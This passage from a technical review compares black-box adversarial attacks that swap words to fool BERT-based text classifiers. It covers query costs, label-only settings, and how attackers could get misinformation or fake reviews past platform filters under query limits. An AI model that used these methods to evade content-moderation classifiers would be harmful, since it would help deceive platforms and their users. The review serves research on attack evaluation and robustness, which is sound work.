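CLARE offers a more direct test of that suspicion. In *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built the attack on RoBERTa, another masked language model, and tried swapping in BERT. Against a BERT victim on AG News, the success rate was 79.1% with a small version of RoBERTa and 78.4% with BERT, but the attack changed 6.1% of words with RoBERTa and 8.3% with BERT. Using the same pretrained model as the victim seems to make the attack somewhat less efficient,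 with little effect on its success rate.

CLARE has three kinds of edit. It can replace a word, insert one, or merge two neighbouring words into one. In each case it puts a mask in the text, giving $\tilde{x}$, and keeps the set of words

$$\mathcal{Z} = \{z : p_{\text{MLM}}(z \mid \tilde{x}) > k \ \text{ and } \ \text{sim}(x, \tilde{x}_z) > \ell\}$$

where $\tilde{x}_z$ is the text with $z$ in the gap. The first condition asks whether the word fits the sentence, the second whether the meaning survives. Of the words that pass, CLARE chooses the one that most lowers the victim's probability for the correct label.

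Before changing anything, CLARE queries the classifier with every surviving candidate for every edit at every position, then makes the most damaging edits first. This order uses more information than BERT-Attack's ranking, but with ten candidates for each of three edits, a 46-word news item would take 1,380 queries before the first change. Li, Zhang and colleagues do not report query counts, so it isn't clear how much of its advantage CLARE would keep if an attacker could make only a limited number of queries.

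The experiments compared the attacks on texts of up to 100 words and used the same similarity check near each changed word for every attack. For AG News, they also tested CLARE's edits separately.

| Attack on AG News | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 63.4% | 7.9% |
| CLARE, replacing only | 66.7% | 7.7% |
| CLARE, inserting only | 68.1% | 7.2% |
| CLARE, merging only | 47.2% | 6.2% |
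| CLARE, all three | 79.1% | 6.1% |

When limited to replacing words, CLARE beats BERT-Attack by only about three points, even though it has a better order of attack and a different language model. The other twelve points come from its ability to insert and merge. BERT-Attack's main weakness in this test was therefore that it can only replace words.

In the same experiments, TextFooler succeeded slightly more often than BERT-Attack on Yelp (77.0% against 71.8%), but its texts were much less natural. Their perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model, was 163, compared with 91 for BERT-Attack's texts and about 52 for the original reviews. TextFooler also added 1.23 grammatical errors per text, against 0.27 for BERT-Attack. When Li, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-2 to filter out TextFooler's clumsier replacements, the perplexity of its texts fell to BERT-Attack's level, but its success rate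 fell to 34.0%. BERT may not supply more damaging words than a table of synonyms, but more of its words read as normal English.

### BESA and SSCAE: new searches and filters

Greedy attacks can change more words than they need to. *BESA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a text where changing the three most important words fails, but changing only the first and third succeeds. BESA masks each word to get candidates from BERT, filters them for meaning and part of speech, and picks the most damaging one for every position. It then uses simulated annealing to try to find a good combination of positions to change.

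The search tries to minimise

$$J = P_{\text{true}} + 0.01 \times (\text{number of words changed})$$

where $P_{\text{true}}$ is the victim's probability for the correct label. It accepts any change that lowers $J$. If a change raises $J$ by $\Delta$, it accepts the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on. Early on, it can therefore take a step in the wrong direction and escape a dead end that would trap a greedy attack. Later it should become stricter.

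With the settings that Yang and colleagues published, BESA's simulated annealing accepts almost any change throughout the search. The temperature starts at 1,000 and the search ends when it reaches 50, but one replacement can raise $J$ by at most about 1.01. Even the worst possible change therefore has an acceptance probability of at least $e^{-1.01/50} \approx 0.98$. Unless the actual program uses other settings, BESA chooses almost at random among the more damaging positions. Its good results probably come more from first testing every candidate at every position, as CLARE does.

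Against BERT on IMDB, BESA succeeded 99.8% of the time and changed 2.7% of words, while BERT-Attack succeeded 84.7% of the time and changed 7.8%. On the short film reviews of the MR dataset, the success rates were 97.9% for BESA and 63.2% for BERT-Attack. BESA took about three times as long as BERT-Attack on IMDB and twice as long on MR. Yang and colleagues report times but no query counts.

SSCAE puts its effort into filtering. Rafiei Asl, Rafiei and colleagues (2024), in *A Semantic, Syntactic, And Context-Aware Natural Language Adversarial Example Generator*, collect candidates by running BERT on the four words around the target and pooling the results. A sentence encoder scores each candidate for meaning and GPT-2 scores it for fluency. Instead of one fixed threshold, SSCAE sets a new one for each word:

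$$DT = S_N - \lambda\,(S_{\max} - S_N)$$

Here $S_{\max}$ is the best candidate's score, $S_N$ is the score of the $N$th best and $\lambda$ is usually 1. If $S_{\max}$ is 0.95 and $S_N$ is 0.90, the threshold is 0.85. The threshold is stricter for words with many good substitutes than for words with few, and it never falls below 0.7. SSCAE then takes three important words with four candidates each and tries all 64 combinations.

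Rafiei Asl and colleagues report that SSCAE left 1.6% accuracy on Yelp after 112 queries and 4.2% on IMDB after 418. They set these against 5.1% and 11.4% for BERT-Attack. There are several reasons to be careful with the comparison:

- The BERT-Attack figures are the best that the researchers could find in earlier papers for either BERT-Attack or BAE, and those for Yelp and IMDB match the 2020 results exactly.
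- On IMDB, SSCAE changed 10.8% of words, more than twice BERT-Attack's share.
- For attacks on SNLI hypotheses, they give 11.5% for SSCAE and 21.4% for BERT-Attack. Li and colleagues had reported 7.4%, which would put BERT-Attack ahead, although its altered texts were much less similar to the originals.
- The query count for Yelp looks too low. SSCAE ranks words by masking them one at a time, which takes about 158 queries for a review of average length. Either the test reviews were unusually short or the count of 112 leaves out some of the queries.

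The filters also let through the kind of change they should stop. In one of the examples that Rafiei Asl and colleagues chose to illustrate SSCAE's quality, a positive review begins "Great location!" The attack changed "Great" to "Terrible", and the victim classifier labelled the review negative. The rest of the review is still positive, but the swap reverses one of its three opinions.

### Why figures from different papers don't line up

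Enough papers have tested TextFooler and BERT-Attack to show how much the results depend on who runs the test. All the victims below are fine-tuned BERT models. Some of the success rates are calculated from reported accuracies.

| Dataset | Source of the figures | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Li and colleagues | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| IMDB | Garg and Ramakrishnan | 62.4% | |
| IMDB | Yang and colleagues | 93.9% | 84.7% |
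| Yelp | Li and colleagues | 93.1% | 94.7% |
| Yelp | Li, Zhang and colleagues | 77.0% | 71.8% |
| AG News | Li and colleagues | 86.7% | 88.7% |
| AG News | Li, Zhang and colleagues | 56.1% | 63.4% |

TextFooler's success rate on IMDB varies by more than 30 points, far more than the gap between most of the competing attacks. The ranking of the attacks also changes, with BERT-Attack ahead in all the comparisons here from its own paper but behind in two of the three reruns.

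Limits on what an attack may change explain much of this. Li, Zhang and colleagues required similarity around each changed word during the search, while the original BERT-Attack only discarded dissimilar texts at the end. The same similarity threshold can also allow different amounts of change, depending on which texts are compared. TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version, not the original. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) explains that a series of small changes can therefore take the text much further from the original than the threshold suggests.

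The victim classifiers differ too. Garg and Ramakrishnan's BERT scored 85% on IMDB before the attack, and the one in the 2020 experiment scored 90.9%. Li, Zhang and colleagues kept the punctuation in their texts because they found that removing it made the victim easier to fool. *TextAttack* (2020) predicts that its LSTM classifiers will be easier to attack than those in the original papers simply because its LSTMs were trained with different word vectors.

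One remedy is to run every attack in the same program against the same victim models. Yang and colleagues did this in TextAttack to evaluate BESA, and BERT-Attack came last among the older attacks they ran against BERT on IMDB and MR. But each attack kept its recommended settings, so the attacks still followed different rules about which changes to a text were allowed. TextAttack's version of BERT-Attack also differs from the original, which may partly explain its poor result.

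Giving all the attacks identical limits doesn't make the test neutral either. *BERT is Robust!* reports an experiment that required every replacement to be close to the original word in the same table of vectors. TextFooler was then by far the most effective of four attacks, because it already chooses its words from that table. BERT proposes words by context, so many of its candidates fail this requirement even when they fit the sentence. A limit based on fluency would favour BERT-Attack in the same way. The ranking of these attacks therefore depends on which changes one considers legitimate, which a larger experiment can't settle.

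### Newer victims and a trained attacker

Papers from 2025 and 2026 have extended the method but have not established how BERT-Attack itself compares. The most useful one for judging newer classifiers is *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025). Its baseline ranks words by removing them one at a time, as TextFooler does, then tries synonyms from the dictionary WordNet. The only important difference between this baseline and BERT-Attack is the source of replacements.

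On IMDB, the baseline succeeded 98% of the time against a classifier based on Llama 3, a much larger language model than BERT, with an average of 430 queries per successful attack. It succeeded 99% of the time against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Against DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, the success rate was 70% on IMDB and 95% on Yelp. Belde and colleagues let the attack change any number of words, which made success easier. Even so, the results don't suggest that a larger language model makes a safer classifier.

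The more recent *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* also tests BAE, which reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 84.2% to 36.5% with 63 queries per text. GAversary, the evolutionary attack that the paper introduces, reduced accuracy to 19.5%, but the more successful attack again used more queries (133) and changed more words (20.7% instead of 13.7%).

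Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, make a larger change to the design. BERT-Attack uses the same general-purpose BERT against every victim. Chen and colleagues instead train the model that proposes the words, so that it learns what fools one particular classifier. They replace words at random positions in training texts, submit the results to the victim and calculate a reward:

$$r = \alpha\,[\,C(y \mid x) - C(y \mid x')\,] + (1-\alpha)\,\text{sim}(x, x')$$

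The first part of the reward is the drop in the victim's confidence in the correct label, and the second is the similarity between the original text $x$ and the altered text $x'$. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Training makes replacements with high rewards more probable. Training requires the victim's scores but not its gradients, and it adjusts only about 0.6 million of the attacker's 109.5 million parameters.

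The trained attacker reduced accuracy on SNLI and MNLI to about 2% or less within 20 queries per text. The BERT-Attack results beside it mostly repeat the 2020 figures, so this isn't a new comparison of the two attacks. Some of the altered texts look more like typing errors than word choices. In one, the attack replaced the full stop after "people" with the letter g, producing "peopleg", which a spell checker would probably catch. BERT went from 92% confidence in the correct answer to 58% confidence in a wrong one.

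The count of 20 queries also excludes training, when the attacker had to send each altered text to the victim model for a score. Chen and colleagues consider this a minor cost because they train against cheap models that they run themselves. For an attacker who trains against someone else's paid service, the training queries could easily account for most of the cost.

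## Experiments with a limited number of queries

Most of the experiments so far let the attacker send as many queries as the search needed, but a real service may limit them. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to fool a classifier with fewer queries, and a few have tested what happens when the attacker reaches a query limit.

### Where the queries go

Ranking takes one more query than the text has words, so the average query counts that Li and colleagues report show roughly how many queries go to ranking words and how many to testing candidates.

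| Dataset | Words per text | Queries | Ranking (estimate) | Candidates (estimate) | Candidate queries per changed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 215 | 454 | 216 (48%) | 238 | 25 |
| Yelp | 157 | 273 | 158 (58%) | 115 | 18 |
| AG News | 43 | 213 | 44 (21%) | 169 | 26 |
| Fake news | 885 | 1,558 | 886 (57%) | 672 | 69 |

Ranking words with fewer queries would therefore help most on long texts. On AG News, the attacker uses about four-fifths of the queries to test candidate replacements, so testing fewer replacements would save more queries.

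These estimates are rough because they come from averages. The estimate of 69 candidate queries per changed word on fake news can't be right, since the attack tests at most 48 candidates for a word. The attack probably also tested candidates for many words it left unchanged, and a few very hard articles may have pushed up the average.

The released code supports the basic query count. OpenAttack counts one query for each word in the text and one for each candidate it tries. It leaves out the query for the original text but counts one for the last word, which it never masks, so the total is correct.

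OpenAttack also wastes queries by hiding stop words to rank them, even though it never replaces them. A script for attacking sentence pairs, *bert_pair_robust.py* (Li, 2020), which exists in a modified copy, hides only the words that aren't stop words. Stop words make up about half of ordinary English, so skipping them could save roughly 100 queries on an average IMDB review without making any attack fail. The script's counter still includes every word, so its reported query counts don't show the saving. If the 2020 experiments used the same shortcut and counter, BERT-Attack actually needed fewer than 454 queries on IMDB.

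### Dropping unlikely candidates

The simplest way to save candidate queries is to skip words to which BERT assigns a low probability. The cut-off that Li and colleagues tested on IMDB saved 14 of 454 queries per review and raised after-attack accuracy by one percentage point.

A 3% saving is small, but it was a reasonable trade. It amounts to about 12,700 queries over the 909 reviews out of 1,000 that the victim had classified correctly, and the attack lost ten successes. Each of those successes would have taken about 1,270 queries, compared with an average of about 520 per success. An attacker who has many texts to choose from, and doesn't mind which ones get through, would do better to use the queries on another text.

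### Ranking with attention and hashing

In *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021) tried to get a better ranking from fewer queries. They took candidates from synonym lists, including the dictionary WordNet, rather than from a masked language model.

The attacker gives each word two scores. The first comes from an attention network, a classifier that weights each word by its influence on the decision. The attacker trains this network on other data (for example, Yelp reviews for an attack on an IMDB classifier), and one pass through it scores the whole text without querying the victim classifier.

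The second score estimates how much damage a replacement could do. Testing every synonym of every word would be expensive, so the attacker groups similar versions of the text and queries only one from each group. A sentence encoder turns each version into a vector $u$, and the attacker draws random vectors $r$ and computes

$$h_r(u) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r \cdot u \geq 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

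Each random vector defines a plane through the origin, and the bit records which side of it $u$ is on. Five random vectors give a five-bit code, and versions with the same code share a group. This method, called locality-sensitive hashing, tends to group similar vectors together because they usually fall on the same side of each plane. The attacker repeats it 15 times with new random vectors and keeps the round with the fewest groups. The word's second score is the largest drop in the victim's score among the sampled versions, and the attacker multiplies this drop by the attention weight.

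Against BERT on IMDB, this method took 563 queries and succeeded 96.4% of the time. PWWS, an older attack that tests the replacements for every word before ranking the words, took 1,584 queries and succeeded 97.5% of the time. With TextFooler's synonyms, the new ranking took 750 queries and TextFooler's own ranking took 1,130, with success rates within half a percentage point of each other.

The reduction in queries compared with TextFooler, about a third, is the better guide to what BERT-Attack might gain, because TextFooler and BERT-Attack both rank words by hiding or deleting them one at a time. Ranking with hashing still needs at least one query for every word that has a usable synonym, so much of the reduction probably comes from choosing better words and therefore replacing fewer of them. On IMDB, the share of changed words fell from 9.0% to 6.9%.

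Maheshwary and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately, using WordNet synonyms on IMDB. Attacking words in random order took 508 queries, fewer than the full method, but the attack success rate fell to 90.5% and the share of changed words rose from 7.5% to 13.3%.

Their result for attention alone, 851 queries, is harder to explain, because ranking words by attention should need no queries, like ranking them at random. They attribute the extra queries to near-duplicate synonyms that hashing would have removed, which suggests that this version was still testing synonyms while it ranked the words.

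The more recent *AdaptiveWordBug* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate ranking, which combines three scores that depend on the victim with one that doesn't and adjusts their weights for each text. Zhang, Ye and colleagues report stronger attacks on Chinese BERT and ChatGPT than earlier methods achieved. But unless the three victim-dependent scores can share queries, this approach adds queries to ranking, which already uses the most queries of any step on long texts.

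### Learning from every query

BERT-Attack ranks the words once and never revises the ranking, even though each candidate it tests reveals more about the victim model. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, also use these test results, through Bayesian optimisation. This method builds an easy-to-evaluate statistical model of a function that is hard to evaluate, and uses the model to decide what to test next.

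Here the function is the victim's margin of error:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \max_{y' \neq y} f_{y'}(s) - f_y(s)$$

This is the highest logit for a wrong label minus the logit for the correct label $y$. The attack has succeeded once it reaches zero. The statistical model, a Gaussian process, predicts the margin for texts the attacker hasn't submitted yet and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It assumes that similar texts have similar margins, and measures the similarity of two texts with

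$$K(s, s') = \sigma^2 \prod_i \exp\left(-\frac{\mathbf{1}[w_i \neq w'_i]}{\beta_i}\right)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[w_i \neq w'_i]$ is 1 if the texts have different words at position $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma^2$ sets the overall scale. The attacker fits the $\beta_i$ to the answers received so far. If $\beta_i$ is 10, changing word $i$ multiplies the similarity by 0.90, so the model predicts that the change will have little effect. If $\beta_i$ is 0.5, the factor is 0.14. The fitted values therefore rank the words, and the ranking improves with every query.

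Long texts have too many possible combinations of word changes to search directly, so Lee and colleagues divide them into blocks of 40 words. They delete each block in turn to measure its importance, then search the blocks from most to least important. An average review in their IMDB sample has about 243 words, so ranking the blocks takes seven queries, while ranking individual words would take more than 240. After an attack succeeds, they search for a version with fewer changed words.

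Most experiments with the Bayesian search take candidate words from synonym lists, but one takes them from BERT's masked language model. That experiment compares the Bayesian search with BAE, a method closely related to BERT-Attack. Both attack a fine-tuned BERT, and each table cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries.

| Dataset | BAE | Bayesian search |
|---|---|---|
| MR (short film reviews) | 81.3%, 87 | 93.1%, 57 |
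| AG News | 53.7%, 329 | 73.6%, 246 |
| Yelp | 88.1%, 402 | 97.8%, 266 |
| IMDB | 95.2%, 592 | 98.9%, 353 |

Lee and colleagues' Bayesian search used 25% to 40% fewer queries than BAE, succeeded more often and changed fewer words on all four datasets. This is the best evidence that BERT-Attack could manage with fewer queries, although they didn't test the search with BERT-Attack. The search needs a fixed candidate list for each position, and BERT-Attack should suit it because it generates every list before changing the text.

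In a comparison that used the same synonyms for both methods, the Bayesian search took 27% to 46% fewer queries on IMDB and Yelp than the search using attention and hashing, and had a slightly higher success rate in every test. It needs more local computing time, because the attacker has to keep refitting the statistical model.

The final step, which reduces the changes made to the text, accounts for a large part of the remaining queries. On MR, with WordNet synonyms, the search needed 25 queries before this step and 94 with it. On AG News, it needed 124 and 217. An attacker who cares only about changing the label can therefore skip this step and use far fewer queries, but the text will be more heavily altered.

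### Learning from earlier texts

All these methods start from scratch with each new text. Someone who spreads misinformation for a living might attack the same classifier thousands of times and learn which changes tend to work. *Know Thine Enemy* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) introduces XARELLO, an attack that simulates this.

Like BERT-Attack, XARELLO takes its candidates from a masked language model, with 20 for each position. A second network, the Q model, estimates how useful each replacement will be. It learns by trial and error from rewards. The reward is 1 if the replacement changes the victim's label. Otherwise, it is the amount by which the replacement moved the victim's probability towards the wrong label.

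In the learning phase, XARELLO goes through the training texts 20 times. On each pass, it makes five attempts at every text, with up to five replacements per attempt. The attacker then freezes the network and uses it on new texts, always making the replacement with the highest estimated value.

The results against BERT depend heavily on length. Each cell gives the success rate and the queries per text.

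| Task | BERT-Attack | XARELLO before learning | XARELLO after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda (single sentences) | 69.7%, 80 | 76.9%, 90 | 96.2%, 30 |
| Fact-checking (claims with evidence) | 77.0%, 147 | 86.2%, 74 | 99.5%, 7 |
| Rumours (Twitter threads) | 43.9%, 774 | 33.3%, 764 | 43.6%, 632 |
| Biased news (articles) | 96.5%, 648 | 56.0%, 600 | 58.3%, 564 |

On fact-checking, XARELLO halved the number of queries even before training, so part of its advantage comes from how it searches. Training then cut the number by another 90%. On news articles, it learned almost nothing. A 512-token article has more than 10,000 possible replacements, and five changes rarely alter the label, so the network had few successful attacks to learn from.

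Przybyła and colleagues examined 67 successful propaganda examples and found that XARELLO relied heavily on replacing pieces of words. A hurried reader might miss the change from "hypocritically" to "hypoclipically", but some of the successful examples would be useless to a propagandist, such as one that changed "from the american people" to "from the my us".

The figure of seven queries per fact-checking text also excludes the learning phase. With 3,200 training texts, 20 passes and between five and 25 replacements per text per pass, XARELLO would have queried the victim between 320,000 and 1.6 million times. It saves about 139 queries per text compared with BERT-Attack, so the attacker would have to attack between 2,300 and 11,500 texts to make up for the learning queries. An account limited to 100 posts a day would need almost nine years to make even 320,000 queries, and the platform could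 replace its classifier in the meantime. XARELLO is a more realistic threat if the attacker has a good copy of the classifier to practise on.

### When the queries run out

Maheshwary and colleagues varied the budget from 0 to 2,500 queries on 500 test texts to measure how attacks perform under a strict limit, which an average query count doesn't show. Without a limit, PWWS had been about one point ahead of their method on both IMDB and Yelp. With 1,000 queries per review, however, their method fooled BERT on at least 200 more IMDB reviews and at least 100 more Yelp reviews than the best older search did.

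Even 1,000 queries is a high limit for someone posting on social media. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* estimates that platforms allow 10 to 100 posts a day, based partly on help pages from companies that schedule posts. Its main limit is 50 queries per text. The table compares BERT-Attack's success under that limit with its results without a query limit in the XARELLO experiments. Both sets of experiments attacked fine-tuned BERT classifiers on the same four tasks, with the same number of test texts in each.

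| Task | Average words | BERT-Attack, no limit | BERT-Attack, 50 queries | BERT-Attack in random order, 50 queries | TREPAT, 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 69.7% | 34.6% | 34.6% | 38.7% |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 77.0% | 30.9% | 16.8% | 44.4% |
| Rumours | 320 | 43.9% | 5.3% | 6.3% | 14.2% |
| Biased news | 709 | 96.5% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 18.5% |

Biased news is BERT-Attack's easiest task without a query limit, but the attack cannot succeed on it with only 50 queries. It used all 50 to rank words and had none left to test replacements. Skipping stop words would save a few queries, but not nearly enough for a 700-word article.

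Taking the words in random order avoids this problem, but only helps on the two tasks with long texts. On fact-checking, it almost halved the success rate. Ranking 41 words leaves fewer than ten queries for testing candidate replacements, but those queries achieved more on the highest-ranked words than nearly 50 did on random ones. An attacker with few queries should probably rank the words in short texts but not in long ones.

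TREPAT, the attack that the paper introduces, does not use a word ranking. It prompts a generative language model to rephrase parts of the text, then splits each rephrasing into separate changes, such as replacing "rise of" with "surge in". It tries combinations of these changes, continuing at each step from the five versions that have lowered the victim's score most. A simpler variant, which submits whole rephrasings, succeeded on 64.4% of fact-checking texts and 30.0% of news articles, but it altered the texts much more.

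The researchers also ran the attacks with budgets of 10, 50, 100 and 250 queries and averaged the results over the four tasks and four victim classifiers. They scored each attack on its success and on how similar the altered text was to the original. Both versions of TREPAT led clearly from 10 to 100 queries. BeamAttack, a word-replacement method designed for unlimited queries, showed an advantage only at 250.

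Even the 50-query results are optimistic for most attackers, because all these methods use the victim's scores, which a platform's users normally don't see. *LBA* and *PivotAttack* address small query budgets when attackers see only labels. *SEP-Attack* (2026) still describes the number of queries as a practical obstacle to both score-based and label-only attacks.

A service could also watch for the attack. To rank the words in an IMDB review by importance, BERT-Attack submits more than 200 copies of the review, each with a different word hidden, which should be easy to notice. None of these experiments attacked a classifier that checked for repeated texts, so they don't show how many queries an attacker could make before being caught.

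A daily query limit protects less than it appears to, because an attacker can open more accounts or wait. At 100 queries a day, BERT-Attack would need five days to attack an average IMDB review, which is far too slow for breaking news but may be acceptable for a fake review. If the attacker can run a copy of the filter locally, no limit applies, and the results with unlimited queries are the relevant ones.

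## Label-only access: estimating which words matter

Without the victim's scores, BERT-Attack can neither rank the words nor compare replacements that leave the label unchanged, however many queries the attacker can make. Like BERT-Attack, VIWHard, LimeAttack and PivotAttack find the important words before replacing them, but estimate importance without scores.

### Why the importance scores collapse

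If the victim $f$ returns only a label, the importance score of a word $w_i$ becomes

$$I(w_i) = \mathbf{1}[f(S) = y] - \mathbf{1}[f(S_{\setminus w_i}) = y]$$

For a text that the victim classifies correctly, this score is 1 if hiding the word changes the label and 0 if it doesn't. In the earlier example, "The acting was superb and the story moved quickly", hiding "superb" cut the probability of "positive" from 0.92 to 0.55 but left the label unchanged, so it scores 0, as do the other eight words. *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) calls ranking by deletion useless in this setting for the same reason.

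The attacker can't choose replacements one at a time either, because the label changed only when "decent" and "rapidly" were both in place. The sentence has five words that aren't stop words, and with three candidates for each, there are 90 ways to replace two of them. If only one works, an attacker who tries them at random needs about 45 queries on average. With 36 candidates per word, there are 12,960 ways.

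A label gives the attacker the most information when it is about equally likely to change or stay the same. If 2% of the masked copies change the label, each query yields about 0.14 bits on average, compared with one bit if half of them do. Hiding several words at once therefore helps, because it changes the label more often.

*TextDecepter* (2020) does something similar with whole sentences. It separates the sentences that support the classifier's decision from those that oppose it, then adds supporting sentences to the opposing ones. A sentence that restores the original label by itself gets the highest importance, and one that restores it only in combination with others ranks lower. This suits long reviews but doesn't help when the text is a single sentence.

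*TextDecepter* reports that the language services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft all returned scores in 2020, so label-only access mainly applies to users of finished products such as social networks.

### VIWHard: a ranking learned on a local model

VIWHard, which Hua Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, is the label-only attack most similar to BERT-Attack. The attacker uses a local classifier in place of the victim to train a discriminator, a network that picks out important words. A masked language model then generates replacements that fit the context, as in BERT-Attack, and a genetic algorithm combines them.

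Ranking the words takes no queries to the victim, however long the text is. But the local classifier may rely on different words than the victim does. A film-review classifier trained on one website might depend heavily on "masterpiece" even if the word barely affects the victim's output. The attacker would then waste queries on the wrong words.

### LimeAttack: fitting a linear model to labels

LimeAttack estimates importance from the victim's own answers. It borrows LIME, a method for explaining the decisions of a classifier whose workings are hidden. The attacker makes as many copies of the text as it has words, masks a random selection of words in each, and submits them all. They then fit a linear model to the labels:

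$$g(v) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \theta_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is visible and 0 if it is masked. The fitted weight $\theta_i$ serves as the word's importance score. The attacker chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \pi_j\,\bigl(\hat{y}_j - g(v^{(j)})\bigr)^2 + \Omega(\theta)$$

where $\hat{y}_j$ is 1 if the victim still gives copy $j$ the correct label and 0 otherwise. The factor $\pi_j$ is meant to give more weight to copies close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises models with many non-zero weights.

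A small case using only "superb", "quickly" and "acting" from the example sentence shows what this recovers. If hiding "acting" alone gives a probability of 0.88, and the effects of hiding words on the gap between the logits add up, the victim model's outputs are as follows.

| Words hidden | Probability of "positive" | Label returned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | Positive |
| "acting" | 0.88 | Positive |
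| "quickly" | 0.81 | Positive |
| "superb" | 0.55 | Positive |
| "quickly", "acting" | 0.73 | Positive |
| "superb", "acting" | 0.44 | Negative |
| "superb", "quickly" | 0.31 | Negative |
| All three | 0.22 | Negative |

With equal weights and no penalty, $\theta_i$ is the share of positive labels when the word is visible minus the share when it is hidden. For "superb" this is $4/4 - 1/4 = 0.75$, and for both "quickly" and "acting" it is $3/4 - 2/4 = 0.25$. These estimates correctly rank "superb" first, although hiding it alone did not change the label. But the other two words tie, even though "quickly" has more than twice the effect of "acting" on the logits.

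This case uses all eight possible copies for three words. LimeAttack uses only $n$ copies for $n$ words, which is too few to determine the linear model's $n + 1$ parameters from the labels alone. The fitted parameters therefore also depend on the penalty, and they vary with which words happened to be masked together.

The weighting may also have almost no effect. Zhu and colleagues define $\pi_j = \exp(-d_j^2/\sigma^2)$ with $\sigma = 25$ and use cosine similarity for $d_j$. Cosine similarity here lies between 0 and 1, so every weight is between 0.998 and 1. Unless the program rescales $d_j$, a nearly intact copy counts almost the same as one with most of its words masked.

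After ranking the words, LimeAttack replaces them in order, using up to 50 neighbours of each word from a table of word vectors. It uses a beam search, which carries several altered texts forward instead of one. Since the victim gives no scores, the attacker sorts the texts by similarity to the original and keeps three of the most similar, three of the least similar and three random ones. Against BERT on MR, a set of short film reviews, the attack succeeded 39.3% of the time with this mixture and a limit of 1,000 queries. Keeping only the most similar texts gave 35.8%, and only the least similar 31.5%. Similarity is evidently a poor substitute for the missing score, since the lowest success rate came from keeping the least similar texts, which might be expected to be the closest to changing the label.

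With a budget of 100 queries, the beam search has little chance to work. An average MR review has 18 words, so ranking them leaves 82 queries, enough to test 50 candidates for one word and 32 for another. Testing 50 candidates in each of nine texts would take 450 queries.

### PivotAttack: words that hold the label in place

Both attacks score words one at a time, which *PivotAttack* criticises because words often work in groups. PivotAttack looks for a pivot set, a small group of words that keeps the label stable while the attacker masks other words at random. For a group $S$, it estimates

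$$p_S = \Pr\,[f(z) = f(x)]$$

where $x$ is the original text and $z$ is a randomly masked copy in which every word of $S$ is still visible. The attacker wants the smallest group for which $p_S$ is at least 0.85.

In the three-word case above, suppose the attacker masks each word outside the group with probability one half. Keeping "superb" visible preserves the label every time, so $p_S$ is 1. Keeping "quickly" or "acting" visible instead gives a $p_S$ of 0.75. "Superb" is therefore a pivot set by itself.

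The attack first masks the text at random a few times and stops if the label seems too stable to change. Otherwise, it builds the group one word at a time. In an example from *PivotAttack*, the attack first selected "great" from the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline". That word alone fell short of the threshold, but adding "character" reached it.

To save queries, PivotAttack treats the choice of each word as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. Each possible group is a machine, and each masked copy is one play. The algorithm keeps upper and lower bounds on every $p_S$ and uses its queries on the groups that are hardest to tell apart. This search can take up to 80% of the query budget. PivotAttack then replaces the pivot words with neighbours from a table of word vectors, preferring those that keep the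 sentence most similar to the original. If queries remain, it tries other words, starting with those with the highest estimates.

Replacing a word that helps keep the label stable does not always change the label. In a review that praises "superb acting and a superb script", either "superb" alone might be enough to keep the label unchanged. PivotAttack would then choose one and replace it, but the other would still preserve the label. LimeAttack's random masks sometimes hide both, so it is more likely to detect that both matter.

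The published settings also make the statistical guarantee almost meaningless. It ensures only a 15% chance that the chosen group's $p_S$ is within 0.9 of the best available. Since $p_S$ is always between 0 and 1, nearly any group would meet that tolerance. The estimates start from five masked copies, so a group's first estimate can reach 0.85 only if all five copies keep the label. If 80% of randomly masked copies keep the label regardless of which word is visible, a given word passes that test by chance 33% of the time. In an 18-word review, about six words would pass.

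Five fresh copies for each of 18 words would also take 90 queries, more than the 80 allowed. Unless the program reuses copies across words, a 100-query attack would rarely reach pairs.

### Results with 100 queries

*PivotAttack* compares all three attacks on a fine-tuned BERT with a budget of 100 queries. Yahoo contains questions in ten categories, Amazon contains product reviews, and SST-2 contains short sentences from film reviews. Each cell for an attack gives the reported success rate and the share of words changed.

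| Dataset (average length) | BERT's errors before the attack | VIWHard | LimeAttack | PivotAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (133 words) | 3.5% | 8.2%, 1.2% | 7.2%, 2.6% | 9.7%, 1.0% |
| Yahoo (151 words) | 20.9% | 39.0%, 2.0% | 36.6%, 3.0% | 39.7%, 1.9% |
| MR (18 words) | 15.0% | 36.3%, 5.5% | 40.1%, 5.8% | 47.5%, 5.9% |
| Amazon (79 words) | 5.8% | 11.4%, 1.9% | 13.4%, 2.5% | 15.5%, 2.2% |
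| SST-2 (over 10 words) | 1.4% | 26.1%, 6.8% | 27.2%, 6.1% | 30.6%, 6.4% |

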